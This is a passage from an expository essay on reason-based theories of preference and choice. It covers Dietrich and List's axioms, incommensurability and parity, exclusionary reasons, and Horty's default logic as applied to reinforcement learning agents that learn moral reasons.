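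Dietrich and List leave open how a reason gets into M. The agent may only need to distinguish the alternatives that have a property from those that lack it. She may instead need to understand the property vividly, as when a policymaker who already knew that an invasion meant war comes to grasp what war is like. Or the property may have to hold her attention.

The theory also distinguishes two kinds of disagreement. If Nadia's colleague still prefers chips to cabbage, he may not have health in mind, or he may have it in mind and give it less weight than taste. Reminding him about health could change his preference in the first case but not in the second. Standard theory treats both cases alike, as a difference in tastes that remains after people have shared their information.

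### The axioms and what they prove

Two axioms connect reasons with preferences. Under Axiom 1, the agent is indifferent between alternatives of which the same motivating reasons are true:

if {R ∈ M : R is true of x} = {R ∈ M : R is true of y}, then x ∼_M y

Under Axiom 2, if further reasons become motivating but none of them is true of x or y, her preference between x and y stays the same:

if M ⊆ M′ and no R in M′ \ M is true of x or of y, then x ≿_M y if and only if x ≿_M′ y

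When only taste motivates Nadia, Axiom 1 makes her indifferent between curry and chips. When "healthy" is also in M, Axiom 2 requires her to keep preferring chips to the doughnut, because neither is healthy. It allows her preference between chips and cabbage to reverse, because cabbage is healthy.

Dietrich and List consider an apparent counterexample to Axiom 2. A man prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant for teetotallers. When "Bordeaux is served" becomes one of his motivating reasons, he starts to think about food in a more refined way and prefers the vegan restaurant, although neither place serves wine. They reply that a second reason, such as "the food is sophisticated", must have entered M at the same time. That is plausible here, but a modeller who can always add an unnoticed reason will never find a violation. Which preferences the axiom allows to change also depends on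 how we word the reasons. If "unhealthy" had joined Nadia's M in place of "healthy", Axiom 2 would have required her preference between curry and cabbage to stay the same, but allowed her preference between chips and the doughnut to change.

The main theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation generates them for every possible M. The proof has to show that she weighs the same two combinations of reasons the same way whichever reasons motivate her. Suppose she prefers x to y when M motivates her, and that under M′ the options x′ and y′ have the same combinations of reasons that x and y have under M. Now suppose that only the reasons common to M and M′ motivate her. Cutting M down to these removes nothing that was true of x or y, so by Axiom 2 she still prefers x to y. Likewise, her preference between x′ and y′ is the same as under M′.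 But the same common reasons are true of x and x′, and the same ones are true of y and y′, so by Axiom 1 she is indifferent between x and x′ and between y and y′. She therefore prefers x′ to y′ when the common reasons motivate her, and so also when M′ does.

This argument assumes that the agent could be in a state where only the common reasons motivate her, which may fail if some reasons motivate people only together with other reasons. The theorem also assumes that her preferences are complete and transitive for each M. Like von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, it does not show that the relation exists in anyone's head. Dietrich and List allow the relation to be read either as judgements about which combinations are better or merely as dispositions to prefer some combinations to others.

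The weighing relation need not be transitive. Suppose a buyer can choose between a Hummer, which is fast and big, a Beetle, which is fast and green, and a family hybrid, which is big and green. When speed and size motivate her, she prefers the Beetle to the hybrid, so {fast} > {big}. When size and greenness motivate her, she prefers the Hummer to the Beetle, so {big} > {green}. When speed and greenness motivate her, she prefers the hybrid to the Hummer, so {green} > {fast}. Her preferences among the three cars can be transitive at any one time, yet the weighing relation is cyclic. If there were also a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only green, she would have to rank those three in a single order when all three reasons motivated her, and the cycle would be impossible. A second theorem generalises this by showing that the weighing relation is transitive if, for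 every consistent combination of reasons, some alternative has exactly those reasons.

If comparing two cars brings to mind only the features on which they differ, the buyer will also *choose* in a circle. We can also explain Maurice's wavering between home, Rome and the mountains this way, by saying that boredom, fear and cowardice matter to him in different comparisons. We then don't need to distinguish two ways of staying at home.

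Nadia's weighing relation has a simple form, because we can give "healthy" a weight of 2 and "tasty" a weight of 1 and add them up. The theory doesn't require this. "Cold" may count in favour of a beer and against a soup, in which case it has no fixed weight, a possibility that philosophers call holism about reasons. Dietrich and List also extend the theory to uncertain outcomes by giving each combination a number W. The utility of an alternative is then

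u_M(x) = W({R ∈ M : R is true of x})

With Nadia's weights, adding "healthy" to M raises the utility of cabbage from 0 to 2 and leaves the utility of chips at 1. For any fixed M, she maximises expected utility in the usual way. Standard theory is the special case in which M never changes and places no restriction on her utilities.

### Reasons that depend on the context

*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List, 2016) extends the theory from preferences to choices. A context K consists of the available options and perhaps other circumstances, such as background music. The set of motivating properties, now written M(K), can vary with the context. The properties themselves can also refer to the context. A fruit is big regardless of what else is in the bowl, but being the last of its kind there, which troubled Sen's guest, depends on the other fruit. Some properties belong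 to the context alone, such as there being chocolate on the table.

Two of their imaginary dinner guests show the difference between these kinds of dependence. Pauline always cares about the size of a fruit and about not taking the last of its kind, and puts politeness first. Offered two small apples and one big banana, she takes an apple. William does the same until his host adds a small chocolate-covered pear. The smell makes him forget politeness, and he takes the banana. Pauline's reasons refer to the context but don't change with it, as William's do. Dietrich and List suggest that following a norm is often like Pauline's case and the effect of wording on choice is often like William's.

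The theory limits how freely a modeller can say that someone's reasons have changed, since M(K) must be the same in any two contexts with the same context properties. But choices don't determine a unique explanation. Another guest, Coco, picks any fruit indifferently when there is no chocolate, and the largest when there is. Perhaps chocolate makes him hungry, so that size starts to matter. Or perhaps the same properties always matter to him, including the presence of chocolate, and he prefers larger fruit only when chocolate is present. Dietrich and List prove that for every explanation in which reasons change, another with constant reasons fits the same choices. To decide between them, they would again look for evidence beyond choices, and they also favour simpler explanations.

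Dietrich and List accept that a modeller must decide in advance which properties might matter, just as a user of standard theory must limit how finely she describes the options. Otherwise their theory would fit any choices, including Herb's. Suitable limits make it testable. For example, if at most three properties can motivate someone at once, she can distinguish at most 2³ = 8 levels of preference in any one state, so a diner who strictly ranks nine dishes would refute that hypothesis.

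### Predicting choices between new options

A ranking of apples and bananas can't predict a choice involving a mango, but a theory of reasons can, because the mango may share the properties that mattered before. Suppose Bonnie cares only about size, and we have seen her choose a big yellow banana over a small red apple. If she is then offered a big orange mango and a small purple plum, we can predict that she will choose the mango because it is bigger.

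Dietrich and List define three ways of predicting Bonnie's choice. A "cautious" predictor requires the new options to match some earlier set in every property that might matter to anyone. If colour is one of these properties, it makes no prediction. A "semi-courageous" predictor ignores colour, because colour does not motivate Bonnie, and predicts that she takes the mango. It still requires the context properties to match those of a context we have observed. A "courageous" predictor drops this requirement for context properties that have made no difference to what motivates her, so it predicts her choice when there is chocolate in the bowl, even if we have never seen her near chocolate.

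They prove that each predictor is accurate under certain conditions, which are stricter for bolder predictors. Cautious prediction works if *some* stable set of reasons, salient in the right contexts, explains all her choices. Semi-courageous prediction works if the explanation of her past choices also extends to the new ones. Courageous prediction also requires that we have already seen every feature of a context that can change what motivates her. This last condition fails if, for example, we have met William only at dinners without chocolate. We would then take him for another Pauline and wrongly expect him to leave the banana.

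All three predictors require a choice that is familiar from the person's point of view. To predict Bonnie's choice between combinations of properties she has never compared, we would need a further assumption, such as a fixed weight for each property. Dietrich and List do not test their predictors on real people, so the theorems show when such predictions would succeed but not how often they do.

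### Are these motivating reasons?

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz likes the model but doubts that it is a model of reasons. He regards it as a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method of scoring options on several attributes, except that the attributes can change from one situation to the next.

One of his objections is that we don't know what it means for a property to be in M. Suppose you prefer coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to come in red cups and the tea in blue ones. If M contains only the colour of the cup, the model still predicts your choice correctly, even though the colour isn't one of your reasons. If we stipulate that M contains only the properties that are your reasons, we can't use M to explain what a reason is.

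Dietrich and List can answer part of this. They argue that explanations without psychological grounding tend to fail in new contexts. If someone swaps the cups, for example, the model based on colour will wrongly predict tea. Testing predictions in new contexts therefore gives us a way to find out what is in M, but it does not define a reason, so Schwarz's point that they take the notion for granted still holds. This is acceptable for someone who wants to model people's reasons rather than analyse the concept.

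His other objection is stronger. If you carry an umbrella because it is raining, the rain is a good reason. But once we describe the alternatives in full, it is raining in both. In one you are dry and warm but have to hold the umbrella, and in the other your hands are free but you are wet and cold. You prefer the first because you are dry and warm in it. Unless you like rain for its own sake, the rain is not one of the properties that make it better. Schwarz concludes that "reason" has two roles. Some reasons are the things that ultimately matter to you, such as being warm. Others, such as the rain, are facts suggesting that an option will bring about what matters. In his view, Dietrich and List model only the first kind.

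The 2016 version could include rain as a property of the context. The walker would then rank {umbrella, rain} above {rain}, and ∅ above {umbrella}, which would reproduce what she does. But this ranking would leave out why rain matters to her. If she bought a good waterproof coat, we would expect her to leave the umbrella at home, because we know that she takes it to stay dry.

Most motivating reasons in the philosophers' sense are like the rain. Jo runs because she is late, and someone goes to the doctor because of a pain in his chest. Such considerations belong in M only when they also describe what the agent values in the outcome, as when Ellen gives correct change because it is honest. M can also include something the agent sees nothing in favour of, if we interpret the weighing relation as a set of dispositions. The theory then fits Quinn's radio man, for whom we put "the radio is on"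 into M and rank it above ∅. On the 2012 definition, Nadia's motivating reasons for preferring cabbage to chips also include the fact that the chips are tasty. Most philosophers would not say that this fact motivates her preference, because she prefers the cabbage *in spite of* it.

M is therefore better understood as the set of features that an agent has in view and cares about. It is still useful to represent, because it includes what she weighed and overrode, which Davidson's primary reasons leave out. It also lets us describe Ellen's two possible mornings differently. M includes honesty on one morning and only her good name on the other, though her weighing relation is the same on both.

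### Evaluate, commensurate, decide

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a looser model with a similar aim, which describes human decisions in three stages. In the *evaluate* stage, separate procedures each score or rank the options by one value. In the *commensurate* stage, another procedure combines these results into an overall ranking where possible, in a way that may depend on the context. In the *decide* stage, the person chooses an action that more or less satisfies the ranking.

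Suppose a teacher has to write a reference for a likeable but mediocre student. A frank letter would be more honest than a glowing one, but less kind. Because an employer will rely on what she writes, she lets honesty determine the content and kindness the tone. If she were consoling the student after a rejection, she might combine the same two values differently. A single utility for each letter would record the result of this reasoning but not the trade-off or her reasons for it.

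The values that enter the first stage are mostly thick concepts like honesty, which describe an option as well as commending it. "Good", "preferable" and "useful" are thin concepts, because they express approval without describing what is approved. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people may act on desires, as Humeans think, but point out that desires have content. A machine that knows someone wants to be honest still needs to know what honesty is before it can predict which letter she will write.

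They also warn against treating such concepts as simple features of an option, like the weight of a parcel. To judge whether an action is helpful, we have to estimate what the other person is trying to do and whether the action advances it. To judge whether a research paper is novel, we have to compare it with what researchers already know. The teacher's letter might contain only true sentences about punctuality and handwriting and still mislead an employer through what it omits. An engineer could reply that a feature can be the output of any computation, however complicated, and that a utility function can take such features as inputs. That seems right, so this objection is a warning about how hard the features are to compute. Their more fundamental objection is to the second stage, because a utility function always produces a complete ranking and people may not have one.

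The model can include several existing methods, such as multi-objective reinforcement learning, which gives each outcome a list of rewards instead of a single number. The commensuration stage might then give one value absolute priority, or maximise one while keeping the others above a minimum. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues do not claim that people go through all three stages every time, since habit can preserve the result of earlier thinking. The proposal is a framework for research and leaves the hardest part, how people commensurate their values, almost entirely open.

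### When neither option is better

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may find that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. Philosophers call values incommensurable when there is no common scale on which to compare them. They disagree about whether options involving such values can still be compared in some other way.

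The philosopher Ruth Chang gives the best-known case for thinking that "better", "worse" and "equally good" do not cover every comparison. Her example in Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, is a choice between a career in accounting and one in skydiving. Her small-improvement argument goes roughly as follows:

1. For a certain person, neither career is better than the other.
2. If they were equally good, any improvement to the accounting career would make it better than skydiving.
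3. A slightly higher salary would improve the accounting career without making it better than skydiving.
4. So the two careers are not equally good, and none of the three usual relations holds between them.

This doesn't show that they are incomparable. Chang believes that they are "on a par", which *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* presents as a fourth relation, not merely the absence of the other three. She supports this with a "chaining" argument. Mozart was clearly a greater artist than some hopeless sculptor, so we can compare the two. We can then imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly better than the last, that starts with the hopeless one and ends with Michelangelo. No such small step seems able to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo, even if neither was better and they weren't equally good.

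Chang's chaining argument resembles the ancient argument that one grain never makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap, so a single grain is a heap. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that "is comparable with" is vague in the same way as "heap", and that Chang's argument illicitly relies on this vagueness. Chang had anticipated this objection and denied that the term is vague, but Elson thinks her defence fails. The small-improvement argument does not depend on chaining, so the objection does not apply to it.

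The argument faces two other replies. One is that the first premise only reflects ignorance. Accounting may be better for this person without her knowing it, and a small rise in salary would then leave her still uncertain. This is plausible for careers, since nobody knows how either will turn out, but less plausible for which of two drinks tastes better to her when she has just tasted both.

The other reply, defended by John Broome among others, is that the comparison is vague. It may be neither clearly true nor clearly false that accounting is better, just as it may be neither clearly true nor clearly false that a man with thinning hair is bald. A small rise in salary would not settle the first question, just as the loss of a single hair would not settle the second. Chang answers that vagueness leaves out what she calls a "resolutional remainder". We can classify a borderline bald man arbitrarily,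 and nothing remains to be decided. But if we arbitrarily declare accounting the better career, the person choosing will feel that we have not answered her question. The cases do differ, but part of the difference may be due to the stakes. An arbitrary ruling on whether someone was bald would also seem unsatisfactory if his inheritance depended on it.

We don't have to settle this dispute to describe what someone prefers. Ignorance, vagueness, incomparability and parity can all produce the same pattern, in which slightly improving one option doesn't make the person prefer it. But the cause affects what would help her choose. More information could resolve her ignorance, but it may not help if the careers are on a par.

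Programs that infer utilities from choices can have trouble fitting this pattern. Suppose that a person picks accounting over skydiving 50 per cent of the time, and picks a better-paid accounting job over the original one 95 per cent of the time. Under Boltzmann rationality, accounting and skydiving must then have equal utility, so she should also pick the better-paid job over skydiving 95 per cent of the time. If she picks it only about half the time, no set of utilities and no value of β will fit her choices. More elaborate models can fit them, for instance by assuming that her errors about the two accounting jobs are correlated, so the pattern alone does not prove that her preferences are incomplete.

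### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Economists have looked for such gaps with money at stake. In the first experiment in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019), about half of the participants made choices that did not fit models combining complete preferences with a condition called certainty independence. Roughly, this condition requires that mixing each of two prospects in the same proportion with the same sure sum does not change which one a person prefers. These participants might have had incomplete preferences, or complete preferences that violated the condition, so Cettolin and Riedl designed a second experiment to tell these explanations apart.

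They had in mind the kind of incompleteness described by the economist Truman Bewley. Suppose a ticket pays £10 if a ball drawn from an urn is red, and someone thinks the chance of red could be anywhere between 40 and 60 per cent. The ticket's expected value then lies between £4 and £6. On Bewley's theory, she prefers the ticket to a sure £3, and prefers a sure £7 to the ticket, because both preferences hold for every chance in her range. She has no preference between the ticket and a sure £5, and still has none if we raise the sum to £5.20, just as a small rise in salary did not settle the choice of career. *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* reports that about half of the subjects behaved consistently with a version of Bewley's theory, and that mistakes and the distortion of probabilities could not explain the pattern.

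In this theory, however, the gap comes from imprecise *beliefs* about the urn, so it does not show that people have values they cannot compare. Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti's *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* bears more directly on that question. Subjects ranked lotteries and were paid according to the choices their estimated preferences implied in questions they never faced, which gave them a reason to report their preferences carefully. About 40 per cent expressed incomplete preferences at some point, though infrequently. Incompleteness was similar whether people's beliefs were precise or imprecise, and also when the chances were objectively given, which suggests that it came more from imprecise tastes than from imprecise beliefs.

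The two results don't conflict, since the experiments used different tasks and measured different things. Half of the participants in one and 40 per cent in the other are large shares, but gaps were rare in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, so a complete ranking may be a good approximation for most choices between lotteries. Lotteries over money already have a common scale, so gaps might well be more frequent when people must weigh freedom against security, or honesty against kindness, but neither experiment tested such choices.

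## Reasons that cancel or exclude other reasons

When two values are hard to compare, people may not be able to weigh one against the other. Weighing the options' merits also leaves out considerations that affect a decision without favouring or opposing any option.

*Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics* (Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, 2024) illustrates this with a story about cake. Leo is on a video call with his mother, and he has promised her that he will eat a piece of cake she gave him. His niece is looking at the cake hungrily, and he can eat it or give it to her. Alcaraz and colleagues assign each reason a weight. The promise (2) and the pleasure Leo would take in the cake (2) count in favour of eating it. His niece's hunger (3) and the pleasure she would take in it (2) count in favour of giving it to her. But she stole a toy from another child today, and not wanting to reward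 her counts against doing so (3). Eating the cake scores 4 and giving it away scores 2, so Leo should eat it.

Now suppose Leo's mother notices the girl's face and releases him from his promise, and he knows that his niece sincerely regrets the theft. Alcaraz and colleagues do not treat either fact as a reason to eat the cake or to give it away. The release reduces the weight of the promise from 2 to 0, and the regret reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1. Together they reverse the result:

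| | Eating the cake | Giving it away |
|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | 4 | 2 |
| Release only | 2 | 2 |
| Regret only | 4 | 4 |
| Both facts | 2 | 4 |

An *undercutter* is a consideration that cancels a reason's weight, as the release does. An *attenuator*, such as the niece's regret, reduces a reason's weight, and an *amplifier* increases it. For example, if she had eaten nothing all day, that might make her hunger a stronger reason.

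Outweighing a reason does not cancel it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) describes someone who misses dinner with a friend to save a drowning child. Her promise to have dinner still has force, which helps explain why she feels she should apologise. If her friend had released her from the promise, she would have nothing to apologise for. An undercutter, such as a release, can also cancel a reason that an opposing reason would be too weak to balance. A release would cancel either Leo's promise or a solemn promise with a weight of 10. If the release were just a reason against eating the cake, with a weight of 2, it would balance Leo's promise but not the solemn one.

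Adding up weights can go wrong even when no reason cancels another. If a man's wife has gone into labour, that is a reason to drive her to hospital, and so is the fact that she can give birth safely there. But the first reason gets its weight from the second, so adding them would count the same thing twice. Heat and rain may each be a reason not to go running, yet a runner may prefer a hot, wet day to a hot, dry one. Dietrich and List's weighing relation can represent such cases because it ranks whole combinations of reasons, but it doesn't show which consideration affects which. Someone who knew only Leo's ranking couldn't work out how a release would affect his reason to keep a promise he had not yet made.

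### Whether a reason can change sides

Jonathan Dancy argues in *Ethics without Principles* (2004) that a consideration can favour something in one setting and count against it in another. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But suppose a woman knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. If something looks red to her now, that is a reason to believe it is blue. Dancy thinks reasons for action work the same way. A crowd at the beach may be a reason for someone to go when she wants company and to stay away when she wants to read. This view is called holism about reasons, and Dietrich and List's theory allows it. Atomists, who reject holism, hold that a reason always counts the same way.

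An atomist can reply that nobody has stated these reasons in full. Her full reason to believe that something is red is that it looks red *and* that she has taken no such drug, and this never counts against believing it. Dancy answers that the atomist confuses what favours a belief with the conditions under which it can favour the belief. A promise may give someone a reason to act only if nobody forced her to make it, but when she explains why she is keeping it, she mentions the promise and not the absence of threats.

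The atomist's reply shares a problem with the attempt to make Maurice consistent by redescribing his options. Drugs, coloured lights and dreams can cancel the evidence of someone's eyes, and a full statement of the reason would have to rule out every such possibility. If we may lengthen the statement whenever a reason seems to count the other way, no example could count against atomism. Unrestricted holism has the opposite problem, because if any consideration can count either way, past cases tell us little about new ones.

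Alcaraz and colleagues take a middle position. They give every reason a default weight and attribute any departure from it to an undercutter, an attenuator or an amplifier. A learner can then expect a promise to count as it did before unless something interferes. Their formulas can reduce a reason's weight to zero but can't make the reason count the other way, so Alcaraz and colleagues would have to represent the drug as cancelling one reason and add a separate reason to believe that the thing is blue.

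### Exclusionary reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz described exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons.

One of his examples is Ann, whose friend tells her late one evening about an investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. The offer is complicated, and Ann is tired and upset after a long day. She refuses because she thinks she can't trust her judgement that night, not because she thinks the investment is bad. Being unable to trust her judgement is a reason not to act on whatever she would conclude about the merits of the offer.

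Another example is Colin, who promised his wife that in decisions about their son's education he would consider only the boy's interests. He must decide whether to send his son to a fee-paying school. If he does, he won't be able to give up his job to write a book. The promise gives Colin a reason not to let the book affect his decision. It doesn't cancel his reason to write the book, which matters to him as much as ever, or make the school any better. On Raz's view, Colin may still think about the book without breaking his promise, as long as it doesn't guide his decision. If counting the book would have changed the decision, Raz thinks Colin should act on the weaker reason.

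Raz uses this idea to explain obligations. According to Heuer (2023) in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, Raz understands some obligations as *protected reasons*, which combine a reason to do something with an exclusionary reason not to be guided by certain other considerations. For example, a promise to meet someone for lunch might exclude the fact that one would rather stay in, but a child's sudden illness could still defeat the promise. Heuer thinks this account has the merit of explaining what is special about obligations without claiming that they weigh more than other reasons. Philosophers still dispute the idea. Moore, in *Requiem for a Concept*, recalls three formal debates with Raz about exclusionary reasons in the 1980s.

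### Settled intentions

A decision can also limit what someone later considers. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that once someone has a settled intention, they treat the question it answers as settled. Suppose Jill decides on Monday to take the eight o'clock train on Friday. She then works out how to get to the station, and she turns down a breakfast meeting because it would make her miss the train. She does not compare the train with the plane again every time she thinks about the journey.

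Bratman thinks an intention determines which options are worth considering, and he denies that her intention adds weight to taking the train. If intentions added weight, people could give themselves a reason to carry out a foolish plan just by adopting it. People have limited time and attention, so they benefit from plans that they don't keep reconsidering. They should still reconsider when something important changes, for instance if the railway workers call a strike.

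Jill may have been indifferent on Monday and tossed a coin, in which case buying a ticket, booking a taxi and turning down the breakfast all followed from the toss. A program that infers preferences from behaviour might count these actions as three choices in favour of the train.

### Whether exclusion is just a large weight

One can object that exclusionary reasons are unnecessary because Colin's promise just gives his son's interests a very large weight. That would also explain why he ignores the book when one school is better for the boy. But the two explanations make different predictions when two schools are equally good for the boy and only one would leave Colin free to write. A large weight on the boy's interests doesn't favor either school, so Colin should choose the one that lets him write. If he excludes the book, it won't affect his choice, however much he wants to write it.

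Exact ties are rare, and Colin might interpret his promise as allowing him to consider the book when nothing else separates the schools. A second pattern does not depend on a tie. Suppose Hana has promised to help a colleague move house on Saturday. She would not break the promise to go to a concert, but she would break it to drive an elderly neighbour to a clinic. On a Saturday when she has made no promise, however, she would go to the concert and let the neighbour take a taxi. If *h* is the total weight of helping her colleague, promise included, *c* the weight of the concert and *n* the weight of the neighbour's need, her choices require

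h > c, n > h and c > n

which is impossible, since the first two imply n > c. Exclusion explains the pattern easily, because Hana takes her promise to exclude her own pleasure but not other people's needs.

A defender of weights can redescribe the outcomes, as with Maurice, so that going to the concert also involves breaking a promise. Giving every broken promise the same negative weight doesn't help, because driving the neighbour also involves breaking the promise. Breaking it must count more heavily against an option when she does it for pleasure than when she does it for someone in need. This works, but the description of each outcome now includes her reason for breaking the promise.

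Someone could also explain Colin's choices by saying that the book has no weight when he is deciding about schools, but this replaces the large weight on his son's interests with a rule about which considerations count. It also makes exclusion look like cancellation. Colin might well ask his wife to release him from the promise, and he would see no point in asking if he thought that the book no longer gave him any reason.

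### Horty's default logic

John Horty developed a logic for reasons of this kind in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). Its basic element is the *default rule*, written X → Y, which treats X as a reason for Y but allows exceptions. A theory consists of a set W of background facts, a set D of default rules and a priority order <, where δ₁ < δ₂ means that rule δ₂ has higher priority. A *scenario* S is any set of rules from D on which someone might rely. Given a scenario, a rule is

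- *triggered* if W and the conclusions of the rules in S together imply its premise;
- *conflicted* if W and those conclusions together imply that its own conclusion is false;
- *defeated* if some triggered rule has higher priority and a conclusion that, given W, rules out its own.

A rule is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. A scenario is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it. Proper scenarios represent the sets of reasons that an ideal reasoner could rely on.

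Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply the logic to a robot that must carry a parcel across a narrow bridge. Someone is standing on the bridge (B), and the robot would push him into the water if it went ahead. Someone else is drowning (D), and the robot can reach her only by crossing. It has two rules:

δ₁: B → wait

δ₂: D → rescue

W contains B, D and the fact that the robot can't both wait and rescue. Rescue has priority, so δ₁ < δ₂. Because W already contains both premises, both rules are triggered in every scenario. That leaves four scenarios to check:

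| Scenario S | Conflicted | Defeated | Binding | Proper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | neither | δ₁ | δ₂ | no |
| δ₁ only | δ₂ | δ₁ | neither | no |
| δ₂ only | δ₁ | δ₁ | δ₂ | yes |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | both | δ₁ | neither | no |

In the second row, for example, the robot relies only on δ₁, the rule about waiting. Waiting is incompatible with rescue, so δ₂ is conflicted. But δ₂ is still triggered and has higher priority, so it defeats δ₁. No rule is binding, but the scenario contains δ₁, so it fails. Only the third scenario contains exactly the rules that are binding in it, so the robot ought to rescue the drowning person.

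If neither rule had priority, there would be two proper scenarios, one with each rule. Horty's 2012 book, also called *Reasons as Defaults*, discusses a well-known example of such a conflict. Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Ranking one rule above the other settles the conflict.

Default rules can themselves determine which other default rules take priority. In law, for instance, a later statute normally takes priority over an earlier one, and a federal statute over a state one. If a recent state law conflicts with an old federal law, these two principles give opposite priorities, and a third rule can rank the principle favoring federal law above the one favoring later law.

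A rule can also conclude that another rule is out of play, which prevents the other rule from being triggered. Suppose Colin has a rule that favours the school because it is good for his son, and a higher-priority rule against it because of his book. The second rule would normally defeat the first. But his promise triggers a third rule, which takes the rule about the book out of play, so Colin sends his son to the school. The logic represents undercutting in the same way, as when the drug takes the rule "if it looks red, it is red" out of play. Treating both cases alike keeps the logic simple, but the logic then does not record that the book still matters to Colin while "it looks red" has lost its usual force.

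Horty also uses the logic to assess Dancy's argument that morality has no general principles. The argument starts from holism, the view that a fact can be a reason in one situation but not in another. As holists say, an object's looking red is normally a reason to believe that it is red, but not for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red. But the same general rules apply in both cases, so holism alone doesn't show that there are no principles.

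The logic handles combinations of reasons less well. Suppose Hana is tired and it is raining. Each is a reason for her to stay at home, but her friend's recital is a reason to go out that is stronger than either. If the rule about the recital has priority over each of the other two, it defeats both, even if tiredness and rain together should keep her in. We can add a rule for the combination, but we might need a separate rule for every combination of reasons. *The Logic of Reasons* lists this problem among the questions that Horty's work leaves open or treats incompletely.

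### A reinforcement learner that follows reasons

Baum and colleagues propose using Horty's logic to restrict a program trained by reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error how to get the most reward. The program's task is to deliver parcels quickly in a simulated world with two shores and a bridge, where people wander about and sometimes fall into the water. At each step, it would

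1. note the morally relevant facts, such as whether anyone is drowning;
2. work out which of the actions its rules recommend are incompatible, and add this to W;
3. find the proper scenarios, and choose one at random if there are several;
4. block any move that could not begin the actions which that scenario requires.

It would then choose among the remaining moves. If it had learned both rules but no priority between them, it might choose the scenario in which it waits. It could then stand still or step aside, but not move onto the bridge.

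A "moral judge", which may be a person or another program, then tells it that it should have rescued the swimmer because she was drowning. If the program has no rule linking drowning to rescue, it adds one. It also ranks this rule above every rule in the scenario it had chosen, so next time it attempts a rescue. This update may be too broad. If the scenario had also included a rule about keeping the parcel dry, the program would rank rescue above that rule too, even though that rule had nothing to do with the mistake. That is harmless here, but when the reasons are more evenly balanced, the program could learn a priority that nobody intended.

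The 2024 paper contains no experiments. Baum and colleagues assume that the program already knows which moves could begin a rescue, and they leave inconsistent feedback for later. In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) built a first version and tested it in simulated bridge worlds, with a rule-based program as the judge. She reports that it learned reasons from feedback and acted on the obligations it inferred, but she found limitations in the design and in her implementation. The tests support the claim that the mechanism can work when someone has labelled the relevant facts and supplied a judge, but they don't show whether it could learn from people's less tidy corrections. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) extends the design to other kinds of AI agent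 and mentions two proof-of-concept implementations, one of which uses language models.

In Dargasz's version, the bridge rule forbids pushing anyone off. She suggests that a program that ranked rescue higher, and so pushed one person into the water to save another, would arguably be reasoning soundly. Many people would disagree, and the logic can't settle who is right, because the program gets its priorities from the judge.

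Knoks and Slavkovik object that an ordinary reward function gives each action in a given state a single number, whereas there are usually several reasons for and against an action. These reasons are also of different kinds, and it isn't obvious that we can always add them up. They welcome systems that can justify an overall verdict by citing the considerations that contributed to it. Dargasz's program can cite the drowning person, so it does better by this standard than a program that can only report having maximised its reward. It can't explain why someone's drowning is a reason, but Knoks and Slavkovik think that explaining this requires a substantive moral theory. They say that little work on machine ethics has used ideas of this kind, and they list Faroldi's *Reasons-based artificial agents* (2026) among the exceptions.

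They also criticise a different system, which ranks several reward functions in a fixed order, because the relative importance of two moral considerations can change with the situation. Their criticism seems to apply to Baum and colleagues' proposal too, since it uses fixed priorities. Once the program has learned to rank rescue above waiting, it does so even if five people are on the bridge and a lifeguard is already swimming towards the victim. Horty's version with variable priorities could handle this, but the program would have to learn the reasons that set the priorities.

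### Estimating weights from cases

Alcaraz and colleagues prefer numerical weights because Horty's priority order offers no natural way to combine several reasons. A machine would need values for these weights, which they propose estimating from cases where the right answer is already known.

Alcaraz and colleagues tested this on artificial data. They generated random networks of reasons, undercutters, attenuators and amplifiers with known weights, and drew 500 cases from each network, each with five options. An algorithm then received 200 of these cases, with the permissible options marked but the weights removed. It started with ten candidate sets of weights and scored each by how many cases it got right. It then kept some of the best, and recombined and randomly altered others, for up to 100 rounds. The researchers used the remaining 300 cases to test the result.

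With 50 considerations in the network, the estimated weights gave the right answer in 90 to 95 per cent of test cases, depending on the formula for combining weights. With 100 considerations, accuracy was still well above 80 per cent. Accuracy remained at about 90 per cent or higher even when each training answer had a 40 per cent chance of being replaced at random.

This robustness is less impressive than it looks, because the algorithm was told which considerations were reasons and which of them cancelled or modified others. Alcaraz and colleagues suspected that this network structure accounted for much of the accuracy, so they tried giving every consideration the same weight. Accuracy was still between 62 and 73 per cent. They attribute 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy to good weights, but their averages suggest a difference of only 22 to 28 points. In a real application, experts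 might have to supply the structure, and Alcaraz and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

Still, knowing which considerations affect which others was often enough to identify the right action in these artificial cases. If human decisions are similar, a machine that learned precise weights but treated a release from a promise as just another reason to weigh could miss that the release cancels the reason to keep it.

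### From what people ought to do to what moves them

All these systems represent what an agent ought to do, and they would need changes to describe what moves a particular person. Suppose a woman in the robot's position waits for the man to leave the bridge while the swimmer drowns. A moral judge would tell her to rank rescue above waiting. But someone trying to describe her reasons should consider that she may rank waiting above rescue, that she may not have noticed the swimmer, or that she may have panicked.

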